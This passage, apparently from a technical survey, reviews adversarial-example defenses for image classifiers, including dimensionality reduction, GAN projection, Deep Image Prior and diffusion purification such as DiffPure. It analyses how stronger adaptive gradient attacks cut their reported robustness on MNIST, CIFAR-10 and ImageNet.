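Carlini and Wagner first examined a report that adversarial images make unusual use of the last principal components, in which natural images hardly vary. This was true on MNIST, but only because the pixels at the edge of a digit image are nearly always black. The last 74 components therefore consist mostly of edge pixels, which ordinary attacks brighten slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner could not detect any difference between natural and adversarial images. An attacker on MNIST can avoid detection by leaving the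 later components unchanged.

They then trained 26 fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every input, on between 9 and 784 components. Each attack took full account of the reduction. The hardest network to fool used 25 components, and fooling it required a change nearly three times as large as fooling the network that used all 784. Its accuracy was still at least 97%, so it lost little by ignoring the other 759 components. The linear example with idle weights predicts this result.

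Carlini and Wagner reduced each image to its first K components, converted the result back into an image, and trained a convolutional network, the standard choice for images, on these reconstructions. The network was no more robust than one trained on the original images. An unprotected convolutional network was also more accurate (99.5%) and harder to fool than the best fully connected network trained on reduced images.

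The difference probably lies in how the networks use their weights. A fully connected network has separate weights for the edge pixels, which stay idle because those pixels are almost always black. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, so the strokes in the middle train the weights that also process the edges. It has fewer idle weights, and removing dimensions leaves most of its weaknesses in place. The experiment doesn't rule out a gain from projecting onto a curved manifold, which could remove different directions for different images.

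Research on data other than images suggests that the choice of dimensions matters more than their number. In *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness for Time Series Application Systems*, Alemany and Pissinou (2020) tested several ways of simplifying time series for a recurrent neural network. Selecting features or extracting trends could make the network more vulnerable. A transformation helped only when it brought the data close to their intrinsic dimension, left few unused dimensions, and still covered the manifold well.

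### The dimension of what a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measure the dimension of a classifier's categories instead of its inputs. They define the classifier's perceptual manifold for each class as the set of all images it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until confidence in the class passes 90%.

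Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, d is 20. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, d was about 3,060 for each class, out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of a single class, it was about 10. A second estimate, based on distances between neighboring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. The gap was even wider for the larger images in ImageNet, where a standard network's classes had more than 130,000 dimensions and the real images had about 20.

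Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the set of images a network classifies as cats fills nearly the whole space, any picture of a dog must be close to it. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional classes, which were farther from random starting points. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, such as deer at 80 and dogs at 133, some samples looked like the animal, but samples from almost all other classes looked like noise.

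The measured dimension partly depends on the sampling method. Pure random noise has the maximum participation ratio, 3,072. If a slight adjustment is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise and their ratio stays near that maximum. A robust network requires larger and more systematic adjustments, which lower the ratio. Dimension, distance from noise and robustness may therefore all reflect how far an image has to move before the network's classification changes. Some correlation between them is expected, whichever is the cause.

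The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because it sets the dimension of the cat pictures that actually occur against the dimension of all the pictures the network would classify as cats. People can recognize a cat through a little noise in any direction, so the set of images a person would confidently call a cat has far more than 20 dimensions.

To argue for a causal link, Salvatore and colleagues model a class as a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random point is about:

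(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is a typical radius of the ellipsoid. In the CIFAR-10 space, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Higher dimension does bring the class closer in this model, but a squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.7, so the model doesn't account for how close real adversarial examples are.

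Adversarial training could also produce the correlation by itself. Most networks in the public ranking that supplied the robust ones were trained this way, and the training might lower the dimension of a network's classes as a side effect of making it robust. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to lower that dimension, so the comparison can't distinguish these possibilities. A direct test would lower the dimension without adversarial examples and then measure accuracy under strong attacks.

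A perfect projection defense shows that high dimension alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable. It would replace every input, including noise, with the nearest point on the manifold and classify that point, so its classes would fill all 3,072 dimensions of the input space. It would still resist small changes to the input if the classifier were right everywhere on the manifold.

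## Can a learned manifold be both accurate and small?

A perfect projection would need the true data manifold, but a real defense can only project onto the outputs of a trained generator. Those outputs must include a close match for every real image, or the classifier will lose accuracy on clean images. They must also exclude most of the slightly altered images that an attacker could aim for. A longer latent code improves the matches but also lets the generator reproduce more of the attacker's changes.

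### What a longer code lets through

The easiest case to calculate is a flat projection that keeps k of the 784 directions in an MNIST image. A random perturbation keeps √(k/784) of its norm after this projection. If the classifier is equally sensitive to every direction, an attacker who works only in the k remaining directions needs a change √(784/k) times as large as without the defense.

| Directions kept, k | Share of random noise kept | Increase in the attacker's change |
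|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 8.9 times |
| 25 | 18% | 5.6 times |
| 100 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 400 | 71% | 1.4 times |

Small values of k look best in the table because it leaves out clean accuracy. In Carlini and Wagner's experiment with principal components, networks that kept fewer than 25 components lost accuracy. Keeping 25 gave the most robustness, but the increase was only about half of that in the table. The networks were probably more sensitive to the directions that the projection kept, since digits vary most along them.

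A learned manifold can bend, so it should need fewer dimensions than a flat one. *Bilateral Distribution Compression* (2025) compressed MNIST digits to codes of 2 to 50 numbers and trained a classifier on the codes. The results suggested that about ten numbers were enough, although the paper cautions that its simple autoencoder may have been unable to use more.

Identifying a digit from a code is easier than generating an image that an existing classifier can recognize. *RPiAE* (2026), which describes an autoencoder for generating and editing images, found that reconstructions kept improving as the latent dimension grew, but generated images got worse beyond a certain size. The paper tested no attacks, but the decline suggests that a large latent space has many codes for unrealistic images. This is a problem for projection, which can return any of them.

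On photographs, the reconstruction error can be much larger than the attack. Shamir and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 whose average error was more than four times the largest ℓ2 change that the usual attack budget allows. A classifier may tolerate an error of that size if the error is mostly blur. But to reduce the error to the size of the attack, the defender needs a generator that can reproduce very fine differences between images, and an attacker will be able to use some of them.

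Tests with weak attacks don't reveal this problem. *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (2018) raised average accuracy under a single-step attack from 27.8% to 76.8% by reducing the data to 80 dimensions, but the attack did not account for the reduction. *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (2021) proposes similar defenses and acknowledges that each one fails on its own against an adaptive white-box attack.

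### A limit that applies to every classifier

A long code can cause trouble even if the learned manifold is perfectly accurate. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a limit on robustness that holds for any classifier under three assumptions:

- Every image is the output g(z) of a generator whose code z consists of d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution.
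- The generator is smooth, so a small change in the code makes only a small change in the image: ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for some constant L.
- The classifier assigns no more than half of the images to any one class.

Under these assumptions, an on-manifold change of norm η or less can alter the label of at least this share of images:

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L, the share is 1 − 1.253 × 0.135 = 0.83. Whether 2L is a small change depends on d. Fawzi and colleagues scale the pixels so that the average image has the same norm as the average code, which is at least √(d − 1). If L is 1, a change of norm 2 is about 46% of the average image's norm when d is 20, about 20% when d is 100, and 2% when d is 10,000. With 10,000 latent dimensions, a 2% change would be enough to fool any classifier on at least 83% of images.

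The reason is easiest to see for a classifier that splits codes into two classes by the sign of their first number. The distance from a code to the boundary is the absolute value of that number, which is less than 2 for 95% of codes. Adding more numbers makes the code longer without moving it farther from the boundary. The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that no other way of dividing the codes in half leaves fewer of them near the boundary.

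The limit falls as the number of classes grows. By the paper's formula, the average on-manifold change needed to alter a label is at most 0.80L for two equally common classes, 0.47L for ten, and 0.28L for a thousand, the number in ImageNet.

Projection cannot remove these changes, because they stay on the manifold. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that, if the projection is exact, an attacker who leaves the manifold needs a change at least half as large as the smallest one that fools the classifier on the manifold. Suppose the attacker moves an image g(z) to a point x′ off the manifold, and the projection returns a misclassified image g(z*). Since g(z*) is the closest output to x′, it is no farther from x′ than g(z) is, so by the triangle inequality g(z) and g(z*) are at most twice as far apart as g(z) and x′.

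Fawzi and colleagues trained a GAN with a 100-dimensional code on CIFAR-10 to see how close real classifiers come to the limit. The table shows how large a change, as a share of the typical image's norm, was enough to fool a classifier on a quarter of the images.

| | Theoretical limit | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-manifold change | 10% | 0.59% | 0.83% |
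| Unrestricted change | 10% | 0.02% | 0.20% |

Both networks are far below the limit, so the limit does not explain why they are so easy to fool. The gap between the rows favors projection. An exact projection in front of the ordinary network would guarantee robustness of about 0.3%, half of 0.59%, which is roughly 15 times the network's unrestricted figure and somewhat better than adversarial training. But on-manifold robustness is defined only for images the GAN can produce, so the comparison leaves out the accuracy that real photographs would lose in projection. The attack may also have missed smaller on-manifold changes that fool the network, which would lower the guarantee.

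In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), one reviewer questioned the theorem's relevance. A smooth face generator can blend two people into a third face, and a classifier that labels the blend as either person is not clearly wrong. The theorem counts such images, although they may not occur in real data. The reviewer also doubted that L can stay fixed as the dimensions grow, since just enlarging the generated images increases L.

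These objections weaken the theorem as an account of ordinary classifiers, which receive real images. They don't help a projection defense, because its classifier receives generated images, which can include the blends. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that a good model of natural images should have few dimensions and not be smooth everywhere.

### Between a 0 and a 1

A GAN trained only on handwritten 0s and 1s takes its codes from a single Gaussian, so a straight line connects any code for a 0 to any code for a 1. The image changes continuously along this line, so somewhere the generator must produce something between the two digits, perhaps a faint ring with a stroke through it. If an attacker alters a 0 so that this shape is the closest output, the projection returns an image unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

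Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that each class has its own manifold, that these manifolds do not touch, and that real data are points on them plus a little noise. If the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise, there is a threshold such that the region where the data density exceeds it contains every manifold, but no connected piece of that region contains more than one class.

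The theorem concerns a continuous generator whose codes come from a mixture of Gaussians. If the mixture has fewer Gaussians than the data have separate manifolds, the generator's high-density region cannot have the same number of pieces as the data's. The generator therefore produces some points where its own density is above the threshold but the real data's density is below it. No training method can prevent this. The theorem doesn't establish how many such points there are, or whether an attacker limited to small perturbations can reach them.

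In GAN research outside security, *Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to prove that at least a certain share of samples must fall off the manifold when the data are in separate pieces. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains that a generator can make these samples rarer by changing more steeply across the gaps between pieces, but that stable training methods discourage steep changes. The generator may instead stop producing some kinds of real images, which leaves fewer gaps to cross. In a projection defense, that would lower clean accuracy on the missing images. Making off-manifold samples rarer also helps security less than it helps image generation, because the projection looks for the closest output, however rarely a random code would produce it.

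Jang and colleagues tested their remedy, a class-aware generator, on three sets of points in the plane: two interlocking half-moons, three spirals, and two concentric circles. This generator has one Gaussian for each class and learns each class separately, while the ordinary generator has one fewer Gaussian than there are classes. They moved points 0.2 away from the true manifold, perpendicular to it, and measured how far each moved point's projection was from the original point.

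| Data | Average error, ordinary generator | Average error, class-aware generator |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

After projection with the ordinary generator, points were more than three times as far from their original positions as the perturbation had moved them. The class-aware generator cut that distance by more than 70%, but on the spirals it was still larger than the perturbation.

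The in-between points caused only some of these errors. Others happened because the search started on the wrong class and got stuck there. The class-aware version avoids this by starting a search on each class. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues gave both versions the same number of starts and used each to correct a deliberately overfitted classifier. The class-aware version's decision boundaries still looked closer to those of a perfect projection.

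This experiment is good evidence that the topological problem is real, but not that the remedy would stop an attacker. The perturbations did not target a classifier, and each code had two numbers, as many as each data point, so the experiment did not test a shorter code. Photographs are also harder to divide up, because a single class may consist of several separate groups. If a defense has a separate generator for each class, finding the closest output already selects a label, so the defense works much like the classifier of Alirezaei and Tasdizen, which was clearly less robust on Fashion-MNIST than adversarial training.

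### The cost on harder images

Defense-GAN's clean accuracy was high on MNIST but fell quickly on harder images. Samangouei and colleagues tested it with a classifier trained on original images, as would be necessary when defending an existing classifier. With 200 search steps and ten starts, clean accuracy was 97.1% on MNIST and 83.7% on Fashion-MNIST. Increasing the search to 1,600 steps raised the Fashion-MNIST figure to 91.3%. Invert and Classify lost 13 points of clean accuracy on a CelebA face task with only two classes. Samangouei and colleagues did not test Defense-GAN on CIFAR-10 or claim that it was secure there.

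For ImageNet, where a good GAN was hard to train in 2017, Ilyas and colleagues tried a variant without a trained generator. It uses the Deep Image Prior, a method that Ulyanov and colleagues had developed for restoring damaged pictures. The generator is a convolutional network with random weights φ and a fixed random code z. For each input x, the defense adjusts the weights to minimize:

‖x − G_φ(z)‖

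Such a network tends to reproduce the main content of a photograph before the noise, so the defense stops early and classifies the unfinished reconstruction. The number of steps plays the role of the code's length, with the same trade-off as in Defense-GAN's search.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the basic iterative method and pixel values from −1 to 1. They allowed up to 500 steps for the two smaller budgets and up to 100 for the largest.

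| Attack budget | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, with defense | Under attack, no defense | Under attack, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71% | 52% | 5% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 52% | 2% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 71% | 35% | 1% | 30% |

At the smallest budget, the reconstruction lowered accuracy by 19 points, and the attack lowered it by only three more. At the largest budget, the defense had to stop sooner because after more than 100 steps it also reproduced the perturbation. The attacks targeted only the unprotected classifier, so the remaining accuracy of 30% to 49% under attack is optimistic.

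The search also takes time. Defense-GAN needed between 0.04 and 0.83 seconds for each small grayscale image, depending on how many steps and starts it used. At its main setting, processing the 10,000 MNIST test images would have taken almost two hours on the graphics card Samangouei and colleagues used. Invert and Classify typically ran for more than 2,000 steps, which would take over five seconds per image at the same speed. The Deep Image Prior has to fit a new network to every photograph. MagNet avoids this delay by processing each image in a single pass.

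### The missing measurement

The most useful evidence would be a curve of clean and robust accuracy against code length, with the classifier and data held fixed. Robust accuracy would have to be measured with an adaptive attack that goes through the search, because in tests by Chen and colleagues, treating the projection as the identity made short codes look much safer than they were. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured such a curve for a GAN or an autoencoder.

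The closest recent test used flat projections. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) built principal component analysis into a network's first layer, varying the number of dimensions kept, so the attacker could account for the projection. In adversarially trained networks, both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD dropped significantly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training may already have made these networks robust along the removed directions, in which case the projection only removed information. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) instead proposes components that each use only a few pixels, to try to keep the more stable features.

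*A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) adds extra dimensions to images, so the surplus dimensions are known exactly. The enlarged images gave 95.63% clean accuracy but made the network less robust. Removing the extra dimensions after an attack restored accuracy to about 85% without lowering clean accuracy. This shows what projection can do when the dimensions to remove are known, but only against an attacker who does not expect it. An adaptive attacker would change the original pixels instead.

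Salvatore and colleagues found a link between dimension and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the link also appeared on ImageNet. But the dimension here is that of the set of images a network accepts, not the length of a generator's code, and none of the networks used a projection.

For GANs, the closest thing to a curve of robustness against code length is a test by Chen and colleagues on MNIST 3s and 5s. The code's length hardly affected robustness when the attack went through the search, so on an easy task a defender can apparently use a somewhat longer code without losing much robustness. Photographs may need codes of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and robustness could fall much further over that range.

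A convincing test on CIFAR-10 would vary the code length from perhaps ten numbers to a thousand and compare the results with the best adversarially trained model, which has about 94% clean and 74% robust accuracy. The test would be slow because the attacker has to repeat the search at every step. Even at Defense-GAN's speed on MNIST, a 100-step attack on 1,000 images would take about 19 hours for each code length. If some length came close to both figures, the learned manifold would be accurate and small enough to be useful. If clean accuracy became acceptable only at lengths where robust accuracy had already collapsed, a better search would not help, and the defense would need a different kind of generative model.

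## Do diffusion models make projection work?

The GANs and autoencoders in the early projection defenses were poor models of photographs, so a better generative model might succeed where they failed. Diffusion models are the obvious candidate because they make more realistic images than GANs and capture more of the variety in their training data. Most purifiers published since 2022 use them. The best known is DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022).

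### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model contains a denoising network. In training, the network sees ordinary images mixed with random noise at many different strengths and learns to predict the noise. DiffPure uses the trained network as follows:

1. Shrink the pixel values of the input x slightly and add Gaussian noise ε to each of them: x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε.
2. Estimate the noise in the result with the network, remove a small part of it, and add a little fresh noise.
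3. Repeat step 2 at lower and lower noise levels until no noise is left.
4. Pass the final image to an ordinary classifier.

The number α is the share of the image's variance that remains after step 1. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps, whereas generating an image from pure noise takes 1,000.

Purification with a diffusion model differs from projection onto a GAN's outputs in two ways. First, the noisy image has as many numbers as the original, so there is no short latent code to limit the directions in which the output can vary. The defense instead depends on the network assigning low probability to unnatural images. Second, the output is random, so purifying the same input twice gives two slightly different images, which the classifier may label differently.

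The noise level plays the role that code length and the number of search steps played in Defense-GAN. As Nie and colleagues added more noise, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best noise level again depended on the attack.

### What the noise leaves behind

A calculation for CIFAR-10 shows that the added noise doesn't drown out the attacker's change. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale allows a change of up to 0.063 to each of the 3,072 values. The ℓ2 norm of the whole change is then at most 0.063 × √3072 = 3.5.

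Suppose that α is 0.9. The noisy versions of the original image and of the altered one form two Gaussian distributions with the same spread, whose centers are √0.9 × 3.5 = 3.3 apart. The KL divergence between them, which would be zero if nobody could tell them apart, is:

α‖δ‖² / (2(1 − α)) = 0.9 × 12.1 / 0.2 = 54 nats

The two centers are more than ten standard deviations apart along the direction of the attack. Someone who had both images could tell which one a noisy version came from, with about one error in ten million. To bring the centers within one standard deviation of each other, DiffPure would have to keep only about 8% of the variance, which would leave little of a small photograph.

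The value of 0.9 is close to what DiffPure uses. In the standard noise schedule, given in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), the variance added per step rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. The variances for the first 100 steps add up to 0.109, so α is e^(−0.109), or 0.897.

The denoiser therefore has to do most of the work. If it were perfect, Bayes' rule would give the probability that it returns a particular image u:

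p(u | x_t) ∝ p(u) · exp( −‖x_t − √α · u‖² / (2(1 − α)) )

Here p(u) is the probability of u among natural images. The altered image is so improbable that a perfect denoiser would practically never return it. With very little noise, the denoiser would almost always return the natural image closest to the input, as an exact projection would. With more noise, it would more often return other natural images nearby. In this sense diffusion purification approximates projection, and it does not correct the classifier's errors on natural images.

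Nie and colleagues justified the noise with a theorem that the KL divergence between the distribution of clean images and the distribution of adversarial images shrinks as the noise grows. This doesn't imply that any single image loses its perturbation. If an attack paired each cat picture in a balanced data set of cats and dogs with a different dog picture and swapped the two, the clean and adversarial distributions would be identical before any noise was added, but every label would be wrong.

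A second theorem does concern single images. It bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with the noise. The bound is therefore lowest when DiffPure adds no noise and returns the adversarial image unchanged. For the CIFAR-10 example, it is at least 30, nearly nine times the size of the attack. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether purification works.

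### The first results

Nie and colleagues reported that an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 defended by DiffPure reached 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They used AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and averaged gradients over 20 random runs. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 without extra data reached 65.24% robust accuracy in their tests. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure reached 40.93% robust accuracy, three points above the best adversarially trained ResNet-50.

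DiffPure also seemed to handle attacks that adversarial training had not covered. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it had 70.9% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1 and 55.0% under an attack that shifts pixels. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 19.2% and 4.8% under the same two attacks.

A comparison on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution face photographs, gives direct evidence on whether a better generative model helps. The classifier had to detect eyeglasses, and the attack was BPDA with perturbations of up to 16/255.

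| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 99.43% | 0.00% |
| GAN, code found by search | 97.76% | 10.80% |
| GAN, code found by encoder and search | 99.37% | 26.37% |
| GAN, code found by encoder | 93.95% | 75.00% |
| Diffusion | 93.77% | 90.63% |

Diffusion scores best by a wide margin, but BPDA is least reliable against purifiers that alter the image a lot. The two purifiers with the lowest clean accuracy, which probably alter the image most, are also the two that look robust. The table could therefore be measuring how badly BPDA approximates each purifier.

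One of DiffPure's control experiments suggested a similar problem. Diffusion models can also denoise deterministically, without adding fresh noise at each step. That version had slightly higher clean accuracy, 90.79%, but its accuracy under attack was only 39.86%. Nie and colleagues concluded that randomness strengthens the defense, but the result is equally consistent with randomness weakening the attack.

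They checked for misleading gradients by running the Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It left 85.42% accuracy, clearly more than their white-box attack did. Defense-GAN had failed this check on Fashion-MNIST. Passing it shows only that the gradients were of some use to the white-box attack, and better gradients could still exist.

### Better gradients

To get the gradient through DiffPure, an attacker has to go back through all 100 denoising steps, each of which runs a large network. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, which takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which doesn't store the intermediate images but recovers them by solving a second equation from the purified image back to the noisy one. The result would be exact with infinitely small steps, but with real steps the recovered path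 can drift away from the one the purifier took, so that the gradient is computed along the wrong path.

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation through a shorter process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. This gradient is also approximate, but it made the attack much more effective. With PGD, a budget of 8/255 and an average over 20 random runs, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used the adjoint method and 46.84% when it used the shorter process.

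The adjoint method had also led researchers to overestimate SODEF, a defense that doesn't use a diffusion model. Under an attack with adjoint gradients, SODEF had 57.76% accuracy, four points more than its underlying classifier had alone. When the attack used exact gradients, accuracy fell to 49.28%, which is four points worse than using no defense.

Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack was weaker here than plain PGD and left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy. BPDA was weaker still and left it with 81.45%. GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers its output toward the input, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under PGD. DISCO, a purifier that predicts clean pixel values with a different kind of network, fell from 47.18% to zero under the same change of attack.

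Later attackers computed the gradient through the full process. They usually store only the image after each step and recompute the rest when the gradient reaches that step, which takes more time but little memory. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purifier, attacked DiffPure with full gradients and measured 45.83% robust accuracy with the larger WideResNet-70-16. Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29% for that network, and Lee and Kim had reported 51.13%.

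Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the code that others had used to compute full gradients. For example, rounding could make the backward pass evaluate the denoiser at slightly different noise levels than the forward pass had used. For purifiers that steer the output toward the input, earlier code also ignored the gradient through the steering. This matters for some newer defenses that start from pure noise and use the input only for steering, because the attacker can affect their output only through the steering. With corrected gradients, ten attack steps brought DiffPure down to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier evaluation.

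*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise treats the original 70.64% as an overestimate.

### Averaging over the randomness

Exact gradients are not enough for an attacker, because each random run of the purifier gives a different gradient. EOT averages the gradients over several runs, which reduces the random error by a factor of the square root of the number of runs. Kassis and colleagues sometimes used 128 runs, which makes the error about 2.5 times smaller than with 20.

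Averaging gradients over the purifier's runs can also hide a weakness. Suppose half of the runs fail if a certain patch gets brighter and the other half fail if it gets darker. The gradients cancel, so the attack leaves the patch unchanged, although brightening it would fool half the runs. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) call this the gradient dilemma in *DiffHammer*. Their attack alternates between estimating which sampled runs share a weakness and giving those runs more weight in the average. To save time, it combines the runs' gradients at the purifier's output and backpropagates the total through one representative run. On DiffPure, it came close to its best result within about 20 steps.

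*DiffAttack* (2023) tried a different improvement, adding a loss on the intermediate denoising steps to push the purifier off its normal path. It also computes the gradient in segments to save memory. Wang and colleagues found it weaker than plain PGD with full gradients, which reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 52.73%. Kassis and colleagues also found that attacks designed for diffusion had little or no benefit once the gradients were computed correctly.

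Randomness also makes it less clear what counts as a successful attack. Attackers who can submit the same image repeatedly need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time. Some evaluators therefore count an image as safe only if the defense labels it correctly in all ten runs. The defender can respond by purifying each image ten times and taking a majority vote on the label.

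The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-70-16 and a budget of 8/255.

| Evaluation | One run | All of ten runs correct | Majority of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 71.29% | – | – |
| Lee and Kim | 51.13% | – | – |
| *DiffAttack*, rerun by Wang and colleagues | 57.60% | 33.79% | – |
| *ADBM* | 45.83% | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 42.54% | 22.66% | – |
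| Kassis and colleagues | – | 17.19% | 39.45% |

The middle column exaggerates the damage done by attacks, because some of its failures are errors the purifier makes even on clean images. When Wang and colleagues tested without any attack, 90.98% of images got the right label in a single run, but only 76.56% did in all ten runs. The first and last columns give a fairer comparison with other defenses. These tests used 256 or 512 images, so differences of two or three percentage points between them mean little.

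DiffPure thus keeps roughly 40% to 45% accuracy under the best norm-bounded attacks, which reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to zero. No earlier generative purifier had done as well on CIFAR-10. But the same network reaches 70.69% when adversarially trained on diffusion-generated images, and it also has higher clean accuracy and needs no denoising at test time.

Kassis and colleagues argue that the failure occurs because an attack through the whole system steers the denoiser into producing images that the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem mostly restates the chain rule. The gradient passes through the denoiser, so the attack can use the denoiser's errors as well as the classifier's. The theorem doesn't predict how often this succeeds, so the evidence for their argument comes mainly from the measurements.

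Their last attack makes smooth changes that affect neighboring pixels together, which random noise hides less well. It reduced the majority-vote accuracy of the same network to 3.13%, and that of DiffPure on ImageNet to 0%. But this attack limits its changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of the 8/255 budget, so these results aren't directly comparable with those obtained under that budget.

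DiffPure's claims about small ℓ2 attacks have held up much better. With a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 78.58% with the smaller network and 80.60% with the larger. Lee and Kim measured 79.45% and 82.97%, and Wang and colleagues measured 74.49% with the larger one. This may be because the noise hides much more of the change. At the noise level DiffPure uses for this attack, the KL divergence between the noisy versions of the original and altered images is only about 8 nats, compared with 54 for the ℓ∞ attack.

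### Faithful images let more of the attack through

Like GANs, diffusion purifiers have to balance accurate reconstruction against excluding the attacker's changes. GDMP shows this clearly because its steering is adjustable. Lee and Kim attacked it without steering, with steering by squared pixel differences, and with steering by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity.

| Steering toward the input | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD through the purifier |
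|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared differences | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Each gain in clean accuracy came with a large loss of robustness. Anyone who relied on BPDA for evaluation would have missed that loss and recommended SSIM.

PixelDefend had not made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure did when they attacked it using adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim used better gradients and found that purification made such classifiers less robust. An adversarially trained network had 69.03% robust accuracy alone, 58.24% behind a purifier with 100 steps of noise, and 52.97% with 200 steps. A network trained with TRADES fell from 55.32% alone to 54.02% with 100 steps and 51.52% with 200. Wang and colleagues also found that purification usually weakened robust classifiers.

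The two likely reasons are that the denoiser gives the attacker a second network to exploit, and that it changes the image in ways the robust classifier was not trained on. Neither would matter much if the denoised image were close to the original.

How a purifier uses the diffusion model also matters. Wang and colleagues tested one defense that adjusts the input to raise its probability under the diffusion model, instead of adding noise and denoising. This is closer to classic projection. The defense kept 16.15% accuracy at 8/255, the lowest of the three purifiers in their tests.

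### Purifiers from 2025 and 2026

Lee and Kim proposed their own defense, which adds noise to the input and denoises it eight times, with more noise in the final rounds, and then takes a vote over ten runs. Its robust accuracy is 56.88% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 42.15% on ImageNet at 4/255, and papers on newer purifiers often use it as the baseline to beat. *Keep It Real* points out that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure and did not design an attack specifically for it.

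*Keep It Real* provides the best recent evidence that the quality of the generative model matters. It studies compression-based purifiers, some designed only to keep the output close to the input and others designed also for realism, which means that outputs should be statistically similar to natural photographs. If a realistic model has lost the exact texture of some leaves, it generates a plausible one. Two of the compression models, MRIC and CRDR, have a realism setting, so the paper can vary realism while keeping the rest of the model the same. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for a ResNet-50 under the strongest white-box or adaptive attack tried.

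| Compression model | Budget | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRIC | 4/255 | 26.68% | 39.00% |
| CRDR | 4/255 | 16.30% | 34.50% |
| MRIC | 8/255 | 12.20% | 21.10% |
| CRDR | 8/255 | 8.60% | 21.18% |

These models are deterministic, so randomness can't explain the difference, and the attacker could differentiate fully through each one. Realism helped in every pairing. However, the attacks normally ran for only ten steps, compared with the 200 Lee and Kim used on CIFAR-10, and a longer attack could lower all the figures. Even the best figure only matches the 39.11% that Lee and Kim list for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020.

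*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure does and corrects the image during denoising to preserve its content. The correction steers the output toward a ring around the input. An output too far away may show something else, and one too close may keep the adversarial change, since adversarial examples tend to lie just across a decision boundary. NADD uses a faster type of diffusion model with fewer than 38 steps, which makes computing the full gradient practical. It purifies an ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for the eight-round defense.

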